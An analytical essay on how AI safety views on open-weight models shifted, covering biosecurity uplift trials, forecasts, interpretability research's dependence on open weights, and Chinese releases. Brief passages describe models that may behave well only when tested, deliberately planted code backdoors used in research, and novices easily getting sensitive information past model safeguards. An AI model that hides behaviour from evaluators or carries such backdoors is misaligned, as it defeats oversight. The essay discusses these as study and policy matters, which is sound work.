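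The researchers combined results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made a person 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies in that range. The range extends from a drop of about a quarter in the success rate to more than a doubling, and the value for no effect, 1, is well inside it. The same model gave a probability of about 85% that AI helps at all.

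The researchers designed this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than the main measure. But Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also reports that the AI group did better at four of the five tasks. In growing human cells, the AI group's success rate was 69%, against 55% for the others, and its members succeeded about six days sooner.

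Between the second and eighth weeks, participants who used AI grew less convinced that the models were helping them, while those without AI grew more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource.

### How the result compared with forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute had asked 77 people to predict the outcome: 30 superforecasters (people with strong records of accurate prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports their predictions. The last column of the table divides the success rate with AI by the rate without it.

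| Median forecast or result | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The forecasters clearly expected too many novices to succeed, and the virologists, who knew the work best, made the largest errors. It is less clear that the forecasters overestimated how much AI multiplies a novice's chances. For the three core tasks together, Hong and colleagues' model gave a range of 0.69 to 2.35 for this multiplier, which narrowly includes the ratio implied by the median forecasts. The trial is therefore better evidence that the work is hard for beginners than that AI makes no difference to them.

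The same forecasters provide the only direct measurement of how far a null result moves opinion. After learning the outcome, 65 of them re-estimated the risk of a major human-caused disease outbreak. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The trial was the largest in the field and its result surprised most of these forecasters, yet more than half did not lower their estimate. Parry and colleagues did not sample the AI safety community, and superforecasters may revise their views more readily than advocates do.

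A co-author of the trial, writing for METR, similarly reported that several people had somewhat lowered their estimates of current risk. The co-author suggested running such trials about twice a year, with quicker tests in between, but only for releases that a developer can partly reverse. The developer of a closed model can tighten its safeguards if a later trial turns out badly, but nobody can do that for published weights. The same null result therefore justifies less confidence in an open release.

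### The opposite answer on a computer

Zhang and colleagues published a study in the same month as Hong and colleagues, with a very different result. They gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and computer-based tasks from eight test sets, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use several AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This effect is large, and chance is a poor explanation for it. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

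Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four test sets where a comparison was possible. The comparison favored the novices, who had ample time, while the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the study partly measured how well novices pass on answers the model could produce alone.

The study had other weaknesses, though they are unlikely to explain a fourfold difference. Ten people answered all the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI, while the other 47 mostly did one programming task each. Participants knew which condition they were in, and the researchers could not completely rule out cheating.

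The two February studies are compatible, because a model can supply a correct answer on a screen much more easily than it can teach a person to keep cells alive. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, also concluded that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. Serious biological misuse would require both, so the fourfold figure is a poor estimate of how much more likely a novice is to succeed, and Hong and colleagues' result is more relevant to people with no training.

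### New evidence since May 2026

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial the company ran before releasing Beam, its open-weight model, to estimate the model's marginal risk. Novices wrote plans for reconstructing a virus, using either Beam or Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Nobody did any laboratory work, and the difference between the models was not statistically significant.

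Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help, citing the small sample and one extreme result. Both are reasons to doubt any conclusion, including a reassuring one. Comparing two models also can't show by itself that neither is better than the internet, since both might help by the same amount. The trial is useful mainly as an example of how marginal risk now enters release decisions.

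A reanalysis of Hong and colleagues' trial matters more for future models. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), SecureBio and RAND researchers read participants' 2025 conversations with the models. They reported in November that the models had often given incorrect advice, including the wrong materials and the wrong method for one task. Models from 2026 gave much more accurate advice. If bad advice held novices back in 2025, that obstacle is shrinking, but a lack of practical skill would remain an obstacle.

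Only another laboratory trial can show whether better advice leads to more success. The forecasters who knew the 2025 result expected little change. They predicted that 7% of novices with AI would succeed in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. SecureBio's staff were less comfortable relying on inexperience as a safeguard. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argued that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

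### Do the dates fit?

The table sets the main evidence beside the positions that people took at about the same time.

| Period | Evidence on biological uplift | Positions on open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | A hackathon with no comparison group | Marks proposes release once protective measures are in place |
| January 2024 | Null results from RAND and OpenAI | |
| May to September 2024 | No large new trial | Bernardi and colleagues urge adaptation, Ngo tolerates a trailing open model, and the Carnegie paper proposes tripwires |
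| May and June 2025 | Anthropic can't rule out serious help from Opus 4 | Greenblatt advises people worried about AI takeover not to campaign against open models |
| February and March 2026 | No significant uplift in the laboratory, and a large gain on computer-based tasks | Casper and colleagues set out how to manage the risks of open models |
| Summer 2026 | No new large laboratory trial | Alexander finds most safety organisations quietly neutral |

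Marks stated his view too early for any null result to have influenced him, though he may have noticed how thin the evidence was. The RAND and OpenAI studies came before the three mixed statements of 2024 and could have contributed to them, but people mostly gave reasons that didn't depend on what the trials found. Bernardi and colleagues pointed to the growing number of developers, and Ngo to the benefits of openness and the lead that closed models then held.

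The Carnegie tripwire is a better match, because it is easier to accept exempting models until a test finds danger when tests keep finding little of it. The weak evidence of danger probably helped change what people thought a developer should assume before testing.

In 2025, evidence pointed toward greater uplift. If trial results had been driving opinion, calls for restraint should have increased after Anthropic's announcement about Opus 4. Greenblatt set out his mixed position only weeks later, although he thought AI could probably give amateurs serious help with biological weapons. Toner was still arguing against nonproliferation in September. Casper was more worried than in 2024 but asked for better management of open releases. Their advice about open weights did not follow their estimates of the danger.

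One good excuse for the muted response is that Opus 4 was a closed model with new protections, and open models were some way behind it. Someone following the evidence closely could have treated Anthropic's finding as a warning about the open models of a year or so later. That excuse doesn't apply to Greenblatt, who was writing about open models capable of giving such help.

Hong and colleagues' result appeared too late to have started the softening, and some people in the community discounted it. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, argued that novices were the wrong people to test, because AI will make experts dangerous first. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* gives this some support. It suggests that people with some university training may gain more than beginners, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. In OpenAI's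 2024 test, experts gained more than students, although only the experts had a model that never refused.

But this reply also shifts the claim from novices to experts. Much of the alarm in 2023 was about people without training. Gopal and colleagues estimated that up to 30,000 researchers could already assemble an influenza virus, and feared that AI would open other routes to everyone else. A trial that finds little uplift among novices ought to reduce that fear, even if the fear about experts remains.

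Mowshowitz admitted in 2026 that open models become dangerous at a higher level of capability than he had expected. Null results should produce this kind of revision, but he did not change his conclusion. Alexander said he was neutral because of the downsides of a political fight.

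## Did researchers' reliance on open models change minds?

Greenblatt advised against campaigning to stop dangerous open models partly because he thought the safety research they allow might prevent more deaths than the models cause. His post, *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*, lists what open weights let outside researchers do: fine-tune a model however they like, use versions that never refuse, and study model internals (the weights and the intermediate numbers a model computes). If this benefit changed minds, we would expect people who work on model internals to have softened before policy staff did.

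### What researchers do with weights

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it represents every word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers called activations, which it passes to the next layer. A closed model's service normally returns only the generated text. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own hardware and record the activations at every layer.

Raw activations are hard to interpret because a single number in the list often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second, simpler network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the list as a sum of a few more meaningful parts. If x is the list of activations, the autoencoder approximates it as

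x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here each d is a fixed pattern of activations called a feature, each f measures how strongly that feature is present, and b is a constant. Training penalises both inaccurate approximations and the use of many features at once, so nearly all the f values are zero for any given text. One feature might be active when a text mentions a particular city, and another when code contains an error. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the method's known faults at length. For instance, some features never become active, and a second training run from a different random start can find different features.

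Researchers can also change a model's activations while it is running, which they call steering. Suppose a feature is active whenever a model flatters its user. If adding more of that feature increases the flattery, that is better evidence that the feature affects the behaviour than seeing the two occur together.

Other projects require fine-tuning a model to have a deliberate flaw. A team might train a model to write insecure code only when a certain phrase appears, then ask a second team to find the flaw. Because the first team planted it, they can tell whether the second team's method worked. Companies' fine-tuning services are a poor substitute for open models in this work. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, found that OpenAI's service accepted at most 512 megabytes of training data and offered only a few settings. The service reported a few summary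 figures, such as the model's error during training, but did not show what had changed inside the model.

It is less certain how much all this contributes to safety. Barez and colleagues, who work in the field, write that it is unclear whether current methods can deal with the important failures that ordinary testing misses.

### One study, step by step

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined whether models represent the fact that someone is testing them. This matters because a model that recognises a test might behave well only during tests. The researchers used six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters: two Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, two Olmo models from the Allen Institute for AI, Google's Gemma 4, and Nvidia's modified version of Meta's Llama.

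The researchers compared how each model processed natural conversations and evaluations. They built a linear probe from the activations at a given layer, a simple classifier that looks for a direction separating the two kinds of text. They also had the models write answers and asked GPT-5.4, a closed model, to judge from each answer alone how aware the model that wrote it seemed of being tested. The two measures can disagree because a model may represent something internally without mentioning it.

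The researchers then steered the models along the direction they had found:

new activation = a + α × c × v

In this formula, a is the original activation, v is the direction, c is the average size of activations at that layer, and α is a strength the researchers choose. Scaling by c makes strengths comparable across layers and models, so an α of 0.1 gives a push a tenth the size of a typical activation. A negative α pushes the model away from representing the text as a test.

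| Step | Possible through a closed model's ordinary service? |
|---|---|
| Send the model conversations and tests | Yes |
| Record activations at each layer | No |
| Build a probe from those activations | No |
| Collect written answers and have another model score them | Yes |
| Add the direction to the activations and observe the change | No |

With a closed model, the researchers could have studied only what it wrote. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that closed models don't allow research into internal mechanisms. It considers even ordinary testing of closed models unreliable, because companies alter and retire them. In one case it cites, OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023, and their scores at recognising prime numbers shifted by as much as 60%. OpenAI has since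 withdrawn both versions of GPT-3.5, so nobody can repeat that part of the work.

Open weights aren't enough for every research question, either. Most developers keep their training data private, so researchers can't study how it shaped a model's cultural assumptions, as James Landay complains in Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026).

### How much safety research uses open models

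The best count of safety papers is in Bucknall and Trager's *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023). They collected 66 papers published between 2020 and April 2023 and recorded how the researchers had obtained their models.

| How researchers obtained their models | Alignment | Evaluation | Interpretability | Robustness | All papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built by their own organisation | 11 | 5 | 14 | 2 | 32 |
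| Through a company's programming interface | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Downloaded as open models | 8 | 2 | 9 | 3 | 22 |
| A mixture of these | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

None of the 44 alignment and interpretability papers relied solely on a company's interface. Researchers in these areas used either open models or models their own organisation had built. University researchers rarely had in-house models, and 10 of their 18 papers used only open ones. The sample probably understates the field's reliance on open models, because Bucknall and Trager started with papers from five organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, then added others that cited those papers.

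There seems to be no newer count of safety papers, and none that breaks them down by model size or use of Chinese models. In a broader survey, Miller and colleagues examined 258 papers from 2019 to 2024 that needed access to weights, most of them in computer science and AI. About 67% fine-tuned a model and 27% examined its internals. Most of the models had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, small enough to run on one graphics processor or a small cluster. By contrast, in 129 papers that used the closed GPT-4 or Claude 3 models, researchers only sent prompts and studied the answers.

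The most useful figures on Chinese models come from *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026), which identified 157,446 papers across all sciences that used language models between January 2023 and June 2026. Papers that used several model families, which Dunivin treats as a rough proxy for basic AI research, are probably the closest to safety research. In the first half of 2026, 87% of these used at least one open family. Qwen appeared in 62% and Llama in 41%, down from 59% two years earlier.

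Most Western safety research probably does not now run on Qwen, since researchers in China account for much of its use. Among papers that used a single model family and had no apparent link to China, Dunivin estimated that 9% used a Chinese open model in 2026 and 19% used another open model. *The ATOM Report* (2026) credits Qwen with almost a billion downloads by March 2026, but that figure includes downloads by businesses and hobbyists, so it is a poor guide to research use.

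The study of evaluation awareness and three recent interpretability studies all used models much smaller than the leading open ones, though four studies are far too few to estimate how common this is. *Deep Noir* (2026), which automated the search for ways to steer models, used models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) repeated an experiment on how models handle false statements, and its largest model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. A paper by Friedman and colleagues, listed among the INTERPLAY Workshop's *Accepted Papers*, compared Google models of 2 and 3 billion. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 57 times as many as the largest model in any of the four studies.

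Researchers also keep using small models out of habit. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) reviewed studies of syntax in language models and found that 58% of the results came from BERT, a small model Google released in 2018, and its variants. The review attributes this partly to BERT having been available early.

### Do small models supply most of the benefit?

In June 2025, a commenter on Greenblatt's post thought he had overestimated how much large open models help outside safety researchers. The commenter had looked for safety research that used the full versions of DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which have 671 billion parameters, and found little. People were instead using Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter QwQ or an 8-billion-parameter model trained on R1's answers.

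The commenter concluded that releasing the best small model is a different decision from releasing the best model of any size. If models of 8 or 32 billion parameters become able to help bioterrorists somewhat later than the largest models do, releasing only the smaller ones in the meantime would still provide most of the research benefit. A developer could also remove virology, or even all biology, from a small model's training data with less downside, because customers who want broad knowledge generally choose a large model anyway.

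Greenblatt replied that people do use the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which can be fairly close to the frontier, and predicted that they would increasingly use somewhat bigger models. Casper and colleagues view R1 more favourably than the commenter did. They write that its release made independent safety research on near-frontier models possible, and cite two studies from 2025. Two studies are compatible with the commenter's claim that the community had barely used R1.

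The best argument for studying large models is that small ones can't do some things researchers want to understand. Seven of the 12 researchers whom Bucknall and Trager interviewed mentioned abilities that appear only in larger models. One wanted to study how models keep track of what a placeholder such as x stands for. GPT-4 did this easily, but large open models of the time struggled, and the researcher doubted it was worth investigating how a model does something it can barely do.

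Publishing a large model doesn't guarantee that outsiders can study it, though. Another interviewee needed to fine-tune a model and found the largest open ones too expensive and complicated. The commenter therefore seems mostly right about how researchers work today, while Greenblatt may be right about what they would do with more money and better tools.

Seger and colleagues wanted to withhold only highly capable models, so a researcher could use an 8-billion-parameter model every day and still agree with them completely. Depending on small models would give that researcher a reason to oppose a ban on all open weights, but few people in the community had proposed one. Relying on open models would conflict with supporting Seger and colleagues' proposal only if small models became dangerous or safety research moved to much larger ones.

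### Could structured access replace open weights?

Seger and colleagues recommended structured access as a substitute for publishing weights. To provide it, Bucknall and Trager proposed a "research API", an interface for trusted researchers. It would offer flexible fine-tuning, the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words, information about its training, stable versions, and related models of different sizes. Its core features did not include reading or changing activations, so researchers could not have run the study of evaluation awareness through it, even if a company had adopted the whole list. Bucknall and Trager expected access to activations to become more important if interpretability methods matured.

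Companies have reasons to limit outside access to the internals of their models. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) says that someone who can see activations and the signals used in training can work out more about how a model is built, and might recover parts of it or even the weights. It suggests reducing the risk by keeping the weights on the company's servers or inviting researchers to work on site. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, likewise urges companies not to let security worries block important evaluations.

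So no obvious technical barrier prevents companies from giving trusted researchers most of the access they need, but few researchers have it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reported in January that most outside evaluators can only send prompts and read the answers. But Anthropic gave Greenblatt the same access as an employee, and OpenAI sells a form of fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025).

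Access to models became a bigger worry in 2026. The LessWrong post *Model access for third-parties* warned that company staff might soon have much better models than outside safety researchers do. In the comments, one researcher complained that safeguards against hacking had become a huge problem for work on AI control, which studies how to use models safely even if they can't be trusted. Another said that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could not use Anthropic's Fable without strict filters on AI research.

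A more hopeful commenter argued that companies will increasingly want protection from their own employees, so they will have to build fine-tuning services that leak few secrets and resist misuse. The commenter expected that extending these services to outsiders would then take little extra work.

Even generous access would leave researchers dependent on a company and a government. According to Stanford HAI's article, a US export-control order forced Anthropic to take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, completely offline. Any research project on either model would have had to stop. Nobody can withdraw a downloaded copy this way, so other researchers can repeat an experiment years later, although the same permanence makes an open release risky.

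Greenblatt wrote that better access from companies would make the benefits of open weights "substantially lower". If he is right, much of the research case for releasing large models holds only while companies refuse outside researchers the access they need.

### Did researchers learn something, or protect their own work?

Researchers who relied on open models may have seen good safety work come out of them and concluded that openness was more valuable than they had thought. Or they may have come to favour open models because they could not publish without them.

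Yoav Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works at Google DeepMind, openly acknowledges the second possibility in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026), writing that academics cheer for open models because they are "a lifeline for academic research (including mine!)". But he is describing academics in general, many of whom never supported restraint. He also sees self-interest on the other side, since open models threaten the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic. A commenter under Greenblatt's post made a similar accusation, finding it convenient that company employees with large shareholdings considered open models so dangerous. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, which is a reason to check the arguments of each.

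Surveying the same researchers as their access to models changed would help show whether career needs or the research itself had shaped their views. Career needs would be the likelier explanation if people stopped defending open weights after joining a company that let them study its closed models, but if they kept the same view, the research had probably persuaded them. The survey could also ask about models of different sizes. A researcher's own work may depend on models of up to 70 billion parameters, so self-interest alone would not explain support for releasing one with 2.8 trillion. No such survey appears to exist.

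The individual cases slightly favour learning over self-interest as the explanation. Ngo praised the value of open weights for interpretability while he was at OpenAI, where he needed them less than most researchers did. Greenblatt had privileged access to Anthropic's models, although he also worked for an outside organisation that benefits from open ones. He declined to campaign for releasing dangerous models and said that open weights would probably become harmful once models could greatly speed up AI research. He would have had little reason to add those limits if he were defending his own supply of models.

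The timing is harder to reconcile with either version. By April 2023, a third of the papers in Bucknall and Trager's sample already relied entirely on open models. When Seger and colleagues argued for restraint months later, they acknowledged that interpretability research needs the weights. Researchers already knew they depended on open models, though their dependence may have grown as the models improved.

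The order in which people changed their views only partly supports this explanation. Marks, an interpretability researcher, proposed his compromise as early as November 2023, as one would expect if reliance mattered most to people who study model internals. But policy writers such as Bernardi, Anderljung and Toner moved towards adaptation without making research access their main reason. Among these writers, only Greenblatt made the benefit to safety research central to his advice.

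## Did Chinese open releases remove the point of restraint?

Bernardi and colleagues turned to adaptation in May 2024 because they expected control to become harder as more developers became capable. Eight months later, a Chinese company's open release illustrated the problem. If foreign developers publish powerful models anyway, a Western company that withholds its own may protect nobody. Chinese releases therefore cast doubt on the 2023 case's assumption that withholding weights keeps a capability from people who would misuse it.

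### The argument from existing alternatives

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Anyone can already download a model that is at least as useful for a given harmful purpose as the one a Western developer is thinking of publishing.
2. People who would misuse the new model could use the existing one just as easily.
3. Publishing the new model would therefore add little harm, and withholding it would prevent little.
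4. Withholding it has costs, because researchers lose a model to study and businesses turn to Chinese models instead.
5. The developer should therefore publish.

This is marginal risk with a Chinese model as the baseline. A rough formula shows what the argument depends on:

harm prevented ≈ attempts per month × rise in success rate × months until an equally capable open model appears × damage per success

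If people already have an equally capable open model, withholding a new one delays their access by zero months and prevents no harm. The delay has to be estimated separately for each kind of harm, because a new model might only match existing ones at writing software but be well ahead of them at virology.

"Just as easily" is a hard condition to meet. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. If a Western company published an equally capable model that ran on a single graphics processor, it would reach many people who could use the larger one only through a hosting company, which might monitor their use.

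### From R1 to Kimi K3

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, was an open-weight reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. According to Webster, it showed that China was less far behind than the world, and probably many Chinese officials, had thought. But one strong release did not prove that more would follow. In *Kimi K3*, a July 2026 article in the Interconnects newsletter, Nathan Lambert, who used to build open models at the Allen Institute for AI, attributed R1's success to DeepSeek switching to reasoning models sooner than many American companies did. Casper's first guess, that R1 was a one-off success, was reasonable at the time.

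By the summer of 2026, DeepSeek had published V4-Pro, and another Chinese company, Z.ai, had published GLM-5.2. On 16 July, Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and promised to release its weights on 27 July. K3 came third on a widely used index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Lambert said it was clearly the strongest open model ever released.

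Lambert thinks we can learn more from K3 than from R1, because Moonshot built it through steady work on data, algorithms and design. Moonshot reports that its changes made training about 2.5 times as efficient as it was for K2, its previous model. Lambert also thinks distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers) contributed little, if anything. If he is right, American companies could not have prevented K3 by guarding access to their own models.

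In late November, the People's Daily article *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) reported that Moonshot had published the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the newspaper called the largest open model in the world.

### How far behind are open models?

Researchers usually measure the open-closed gap by finding the first closed model that performed about as well as a given open model, then counting the months between the two releases. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, measured the gap in hacking skills this way. Each model got five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws in software or breaking a cipher. The open model GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February, which puts the gap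 at roughly four months.

The same researchers also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which they estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. AISI trusts this result less, partly because it has only a few such networks and partly because a model might stall through poor planning rather than a lack of hacking skill.

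Estimates of the gap in overall ability are less precise. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had earlier put it at four to eight months, using other organisations' data. Lambert thought K3 had cut it from a much-debated six to nine months to "say 3-5 months". His figure was a judgement based on K3's published scores, made before anyone outside Moonshot had the weights.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
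|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Hacking skills of open models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on a long simulated attack | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, earlier report | Overall ability, from external data | 4 to 8 months |
| Lambert, July 2026 | Overall ability of Kimi K3, by judgement | 3 to 5 months |

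Lambert's range is probably a little too short. In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suspected that Moonshot had tuned K3 to do well on popular tests at the expense of other work. Clark was writing about a competitor, but British and American government testers also found a weakness. The Decoder reported that K3 beat GLM-5.2 on a test built from 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

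A gap of a few months can mean a large difference in skill because progress is uneven. The method shows how long ago closed models were as good as today's open models, so it can't show how long open models will take to match today's closed ones. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded, and GLM-5.2 matched only models from before those jumps. AISI declined to predict whether open models would make similar jumps on the same schedule.

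### What the argument leaves out

Moonshot could not have justified releasing K3 by pointing to existing alternatives, because no open model was as good. That argument only justifies releases up to the level of the best open model. Some developer is always the first to exceed that level, and the marginal risk of its release is whatever risk the new capability adds.

The same limit applies to the most capable Western models. Seger and colleagues wanted to withhold highly capable models, and in mid-2026 the most capable ones were still closed and ahead of the open ones. Publishing one would have given everyone several months of progress at once. Lambert, who opposes restrictions on open models, thought the harm from publishing Mythos would have been fairly minor, but he also called it "an incredibly safe equilibrium" for the best models to stay closed for several months before open ones catch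 up.

Chinese releases shortened the delay gained by withholding a model, but they did not make withholding pointless. Ngo thought in 2024 that open models were a year or two behind. If the true figure is now four to seven months, withholding a leading model prevents between a sixth and three-fifths as much harm as he would have expected, other things being equal. Whether that still outweighs the downsides of withholding depends on what defenders can do in that time.

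The argument also judges releases one at a time. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, notes that many small additions to risk can sum to a large one. Suppose that 20 in every 1,000 attempts at some harmful task succeed without AI. Companies then publish ten models, one after another, and each raises the success rate by a tenth over the best model already available. After ten releases the number of successes per 1,000 attempts is

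20 × 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 52

The largest increase, from the ninth model to the tenth, is fewer than five successes per 1,000. Every company could truthfully say that its own release made little difference, even though together they have added 32 successes per 1,000.

This doesn't mean that any one company could have prevented much of the harm. Suppose people make 100 attempts a month, and the company with the tenth model withholds it. That prevents about half a success a month, or a little over two in total if a rival publishes an equal model five months later. If the rival publishes within a week, withholding the model prevents almost nothing. Preventing most of the 32 extra successes would have required most of the companies to hold back.

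The cumulative risk objection is therefore a good reason for joint restraint but a weak one for restraint by a single company. The existing alternatives argument doesn't count against joint restraint, because it depends on the other side releasing models anyway. If American and Chinese developers each release models because the other will, both may be reasoning correctly, and both may still prefer an agreement under which neither does.

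Such an agreement would be hard to reach. Lambert doubts that anyone can effectively ban a digital product, and he expects open models to cross every important threshold eventually, regardless of the law. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference, says that proposals based on the risk of losing control of AI are unlikely to get far with China, but that narrower cooperation against people who would misuse AI for hacking or for biological or chemical attacks may be more viable.

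### Will Chinese companies keep publishing weights?

The case for giving up on restraint depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their best models. They have had practical reasons to do so. Lambert thinks they needed open releases to win users, attention and feedback, especially around San Francisco. Webster adds that a shortage of chips makes it hard for them to serve many customers while training the next model. Neither reason is permanent, and a company with enough paying customers and chips might prefer to keep its best model to itself, as Alibaba did with its largest models until 2026.

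The Chinese government could also stop the releases. In July 2026 analysts warned that a policy change might be imminent, according to *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026). Nine days later Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should "encourage open source". Lambert took this as a direct commitment to open models. Sheehan was more cautious in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* (2026). He pointed out that China had used nearly the same line since 2023 and that it appeared only once in the speech. He would have expected something stronger if Beijing were fully set on openness.

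Xi also called for AI to remain under human control, and he ended by saying that governments should keep refining measures "to forestall loss of control". Sheehan found this language much stronger than usual, though he warned that "control" in Chinese policy can mean control by the state or industry as well as by humans. Webster concluded that Beijing had not decided how to balance the two aims. Trivium China, a consultancy, expected no retreat from open source but thought new releases might face tighter controls. Sheehan and Webster are more convincing than Lambert because they read the line on open source together with the rest of the speech and earlier documents.

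Beijing's actions since then fit their reading. In October it published a draft list of technologies whose export it would ban or restrict, with 23 new entries on AI. The bans described in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) cover technologies such as models trained on sensitive national data and AI agents used in defence, which are very different from an ordinary open release. A column in Singapore's The Straits Times, *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), concluded that Beijing was letting open releases continue while making clear that it could stop them.

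Companies have begun to hold back a little on their own. On 14 August Z.ai announced that it would delay the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety checks because the model was so good at hacking, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese company had publicly given safety as the reason for a delay before. Z.ai published the weights later that month.

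DeepSeek went further on 3 December 2026, when it published rules for deciding which weights to release. It compares each model with the best open and closed models, separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The table is based on TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) and ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

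| Tier | How capable the model is in a risk area | When DeepSeek may publish the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Under standard procedures |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open model, but below the closed frontier | After mitigation, testing without outside filters, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the closed frontier | Only with a documented safety margin below the company's red lines |

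The lowest tier turns the argument from existing alternatives into a rule. The upper two tiers are stricter, because they require extra checks even for a model that only equals the best open one. Those checks include a comparison with fixed red lines, which guards against the slow build-up in the ten-model example. A Chinese report on the policy, *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), adds that DeepSeek will record each release's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one.

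It is unclear how much the policy will restrain DeepSeek. ChinaTechNews notes that the company relies on expert judgement rather than numerical limits, and has not promised to publish its full analysis for top-tier models. The policy is also too new for anyone to know whether DeepSeek will withhold a model it would otherwise have published. Still, the policy makes it harder to claim that Chinese developers will publish everything regardless of risk.

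### Who changed their mind because of China?

DeepSeek's R1 came too late to explain the mixed positions of 2023 and 2024, though it made Bernardi and colleagues' forecast about the number of developers look accurate. Ngo wanted a compulsory delay if open models caught up, and by that reasoning a narrower gap between open and closed models calls for more restraint.

Of the people who later explained their positions, Casper gives Chinese releases the most weight. He softened in the sense that he works on making releases safer and does not campaign to stop them, but he also became more worried. Lambert cites the inevitability of open models as a reason not to restrict them, but he was building open models long before K3, so he is not an example of someone who changed his mind.

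Others saw the same releases mainly as bad news. Clark wrote that most ideas about AI safety and policy depend on control, with a few companies running closed models that governments can oversee, and that models like K3 would "completely change this". He expected both large benefits, including a boom in new businesses, and harms that nobody can yet foresee. His company sells closed models and stands to lose from K3, but he could still be right about its effect on oversight.

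If Chinese releases had been the main cause, opinion should have shifted abruptly after January 2025, in Europe as much as in Washington. The statements on record show no such shift. In Brussels, Özcan and Petropoulos were still calling new open releases uncontrolled experiments in 2026. Two people are a small sample, but their statements don't suggest that K3 or its predecessors persuaded people there to relax.

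Unlike the uplift studies, the explanation based on Chinese releases accounts for why several people became more worried about open models during 2025 and 2026 without pressing developers harder to withhold them. This makes sense if they thought the releases were dangerous but unstoppable. Casper openly reasons this way, and others may do so without having written it down.

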